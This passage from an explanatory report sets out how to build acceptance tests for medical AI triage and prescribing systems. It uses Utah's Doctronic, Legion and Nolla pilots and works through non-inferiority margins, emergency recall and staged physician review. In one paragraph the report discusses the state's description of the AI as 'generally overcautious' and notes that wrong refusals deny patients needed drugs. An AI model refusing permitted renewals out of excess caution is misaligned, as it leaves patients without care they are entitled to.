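A second approach is to require a router to do as well as clinicians. *Healthcare AI*, the State of Utah's slides for its medical licensing board, reports early data from the Doctronic pilot in which reviewers agreed with the AI as often as with one another. Like the usual check on automated judges, this standard is easier to meet when reviewers are less careful. The slides also announce an independent evaluation and third-party checks on the reported data.

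Medical researchers test parity more strictly, with a non-inferiority test. They first choose a margin δ, the largest shortfall they would accept. The new system passes if the whole confidence interval for the difference in accuracy (system minus clinician) lies above −δ. Unlike an equivalence test, a non-inferiority test doesn't limit how much better the system may be.

Suppose a panel has labelled 400 questions. A doctor who was not on the panel matches 360 of its labels (90%), and the router matches 356 (89%). Only the doctor is right on 22 questions and only the router on 18. The difference is −1 point, with a standard error of

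√(40/400 − 0.01²) / √400 = 1.6 points

The 95% interval runs from −4.1 to +2.1 points. The router is non-inferior if the margin is five points, but not if it is three. The clinic must therefore set the margin before anyone sees the results, and justify it by the harm that a shortfall of that size would cause.

A margin of five points may be harmless for sorting questions by type. But if 1% of messages are emergencies, a router could miss every one and still be within five points of the doctor on overall accuracy for urgency. The margin should apply to recall on emergencies, where five points means the router misses up to five more in every 100 than the doctor does. If the two are equally good and differ on 10% of emergencies, an 80% chance of showing that the router is within the margin requires about 310 emergencies for a margin of five points and 7,840 for a margin of one.

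If each new version of a router only has to be non-inferior to the previous one, four successive versions could each lose two points of accuracy and still pass, leaving the clinic with a router eight points worse than the original. Comparing every version with the same clinicians, or with the first version, prevents this.

#### Limits on particular harms

The remaining approach starts from an outcome the clinic wants to avoid. A limit of one missed emergency in 100 means a recall of at least 99%, which takes 299 emergencies with no misses to demonstrate. Collecting that many cases is expensive, but unlike an overall accuracy of 95%, the limit has a clear meaning for patients.

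Some harms are easier to prevent by restricting what the system may do. Legion's AI may not start a new drug, change a dose or renew antipsychotics. It must pass the patient to a human if the patient asks, or if it detects suicidal thoughts, signs of mania, severe side effects or a pregnancy. A ban on certain drugs works however inaccurate the AI is, but the AI has to recognise suicidal thoughts before it can pass the patient on. Recognising them is a routing task with its own recall. A 99% agreement rate over all requests shows little about that recall, because few requests will involve suicidal thoughts.

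In a status report on the first three months, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* describes disagreements between the AI and clinicians by their possible consequences. Doctronic rated none of them above "minor-to-moderate risk". Neither the company nor the public had reported a serious safety incident. Severity ratings are more informative than an agreement rate alone, though here the company rated its own system. Clinicians still had to authorise every request at that point, so the absence of incidents is weak evidence of how the AI would perform alone. The Office wanted more time before drawing firm conclusions.

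The state's slides describe the system as generally overcautious and call this good. A cautious cut-off is reasonable if a wrong renewal does much more harm than a wrong refusal. But a wrong refusal can leave someone without a drug they need, and improving access to drugs was a main purpose of the pilot.

A router that handles emergencies should first have to meet a limit on missed emergencies, with a second limit on false alarms so that the developer can't meet the first by flagging everything. Where nobody can say what level of harm is acceptable, it also helps to require that the router do as well as clinicians, which at least ties the threshold to current care. A fixed overall accuracy is the weakest of these requirements unless all mistakes matter about equally.

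### Nolla Health's acne prescriptions

Utah's pilot with Nolla Health shows how a regulator can loosen oversight in stages. Nolla's app issues first prescriptions for acne, while Doctronic and Legion only renew existing prescriptions. Adults in Utah fill in a questionnaire and scan their faces, and the AI chooses a treatment. ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) reports that the AI can select only from pre-approved options, that all of the drugs are topical, and that severe acne is excluded. The system therefore works much like a router whose classes are a fixed list of treatments.

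ABC News' *Utah medical company announces 'AI-powered prescriptions'* (2026) sets out the company's plan:

- For the first 100 patients, two physicians independently review and approve every prescription before the patient receives it. This stage lasts at least four weeks.
- For up to 500 patients after that, the AI issues prescriptions directly and a physician reviews every case afterwards, at least weekly. This stage lasts at least eight weeks.
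- From then on, a physician reviews a 10% sample each month, along with every case that involves a side effect or an escalation.

To move to the next stage, Nolla has to meet safety targets, including 95% agreement with physicians and no serious adverse events, and get the state's written approval. ASCO AI in Oncology describes the reviews differently, with one physician in the first stage, daily reviews in the second and weekly samples in the third. With weekly rather than daily reviews, patients could use the wrong treatment for several days before a physician notices.

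The next table shows the lower bounds on agreement that follow from meeting the targets in the Legion and Nolla pilots, counting one prescription per patient. The bounds are one-sided, at 95% confidence.

| Stage | Agreement required | Disagreements allowed | Lower bound for a system that just passes | Disagreements allowed if the lower bound had to meet the target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legion, first 250 requests | Above 98% | 4 | 96.4% | 1 |
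| Legion, next 1,000 requests | Above 99% | 9 | 98.4% | 4 |
| Nolla, first 100 patients | 95% | 5 | 89.8% | 1 |
| Nolla, next 500 patients | 95% | 25 | 93.1% | 16 |

If the regulators compare the observed rate with the target, as the wording suggests, a system can pass every stage without demonstrating the required agreement. The stages still help, because a system whose true rate was 93% would have a 29% chance of passing Nolla's first stage but only about a 1% chance of passing both. The evidence is also weakest at a stage when physicians can still stop a bad prescription, which is a good reason to begin with a small number of patients.

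Nolla says clinicians have already agreed with more than 96% of the AI's recommendations in real cases. An observed rate of 96% would show that the true rate is above 95% only if it came from about 1,350 cases or more.

The target of no serious adverse events is harder to interpret. By the rule of three, observing none in 100 patients gives an upper 95% confidence limit of 3% for the true rate, and observing none in 500 gives 0.6%, or one patient in 167. Showing that the rate is below one in 1,000 would take about 3,000 patients with no serious events. Also, two physicians could block any dangerous prescription during the first stage, so a result of no events would reflect the safety of the AI and the physicians together, and only the second stage tests the AI prescribing alone.

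An absence of serious reactions may reflect the safety of the drugs more than the quality of the AI's choices. Nolla chose acne partly because its treatment is well understood and low in risk. If one patient in 10,000 has a serious reaction to these creams and gels, whoever prescribes them, there is a 95% chance that none of 500 patients would have one, even if the AI had often picked a useless treatment. Of the published targets, only the agreement rate could reveal such poor choices.

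The third stage could miss rare mistakes. If the AI issues 1,000 prescriptions in a month and five are wrong, a 10% sample has a 59% chance of including none of the five. The review of side effects will catch some of the mistakes that the sample misses, but it won't catch a spot that the AI mistook for acne if the patient never complains.

The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) leaves the details of safety to an attachment. It runs for 12 months from the day Nolla makes the service available and notifies the state. Nolla's own final proposal and safety protocol are binding, and the proposal can be changed only if all parties sign. The terms grant "regulatory mitigation only" and state that the agreement is not an endorsement. Nolla may not use its terms of service to exclude liability for physical or medical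 harm caused by the AI. It may share data with auditors vetted by the Office so that they can check its statistics, provided that nobody can identify individual patients from the data.

Utah's medical board wrote to the state about Doctronic, worried that its AI would authorise refills without the necessary clinical oversight. The Utah Department of Commerce replied in *Medical Board Doctronic Response* (2026) that a physician was still reviewing and approving every renewal. Sara Gerke, a law professor at the University of Illinois, told ASCO AI in Oncology that a state can waive only its own rules. She asked whether Nolla's software is a medical device under federal law and therefore needed review by the Food and Drug Administration before the pilot began, which meeting Utah's targets would not settle.

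### Acceptance tests for patients' messages

Utah can monitor its pilots on real patients, but developers of message routers often have no real messages to test on. Messages sent through a patient portal, a clinic's secure website, are protected health information, which *Clinical Communication Processing with Models Trained on LLM-Generated Synthetic Data* (2026) gives as a reason for testing portal-message triage on synthetic data. In its tests, the language model Qwen, given no examples, had a macro-F1 of only 0.295 on urgency, and small models trained for the task did far better. Those results show that the training worked on artificial messages, but a clinic could not use them to accept a router for its own inbox.

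*Medical Triage as Pairwise Ranking* (Gatto, Seegmiller and colleagues, 2026) ranks messages by urgency instead of assigning them to urgency classes. Its public test has 1,569 messages, some with real health records, and more than 2,000 pairs. For each pair, the system decides which message is more urgent, and these decisions are combined to sort a physician's inbox. This suits a physician who will read everything by the evening. A clinic that can't read everything still needs a cut-off position in the queue and an acceptance threshold, such as the share of emergencies that must appear among the first 50 messages. Pairwise accuracy doesn't show whether a system meets that threshold, because a system could order most pairs correctly and still leave an unusual emergency near the bottom.

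*OPTIC* (2025) uses only two classes, "Admin" and "Clinical". GPT-4, since superseded, labelled messages, and BERT, a smaller language model, learned from those labels how to sort them. This is a cheap way to build a router, but if a developer also used GPT-4's labels for the acceptance test, the test would count the router as correct when it repeated GPT-4's mistakes.

A clinic deciding whether to accept such a router could set a separate threshold for each class. Filing a clinical message as administrative might delay care, while the opposite mistake wastes a few minutes of a nurse's time. The clinic might therefore require a recall of 99% for clinical messages and 90% for administrative ones. If it allows two errors in each class, it needs 628 clinical and 61 administrative messages, drawn at random from its own inbox and labelled by experts. The router has to pass both tests, so the clinic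 doesn't need to correct for running two.

The labels would need as much care as the router. If 1% of the 628 messages labelled clinical were really administrative, a perfect router would appear to miss about six clinical messages and would fail the test 19 times out of 20.
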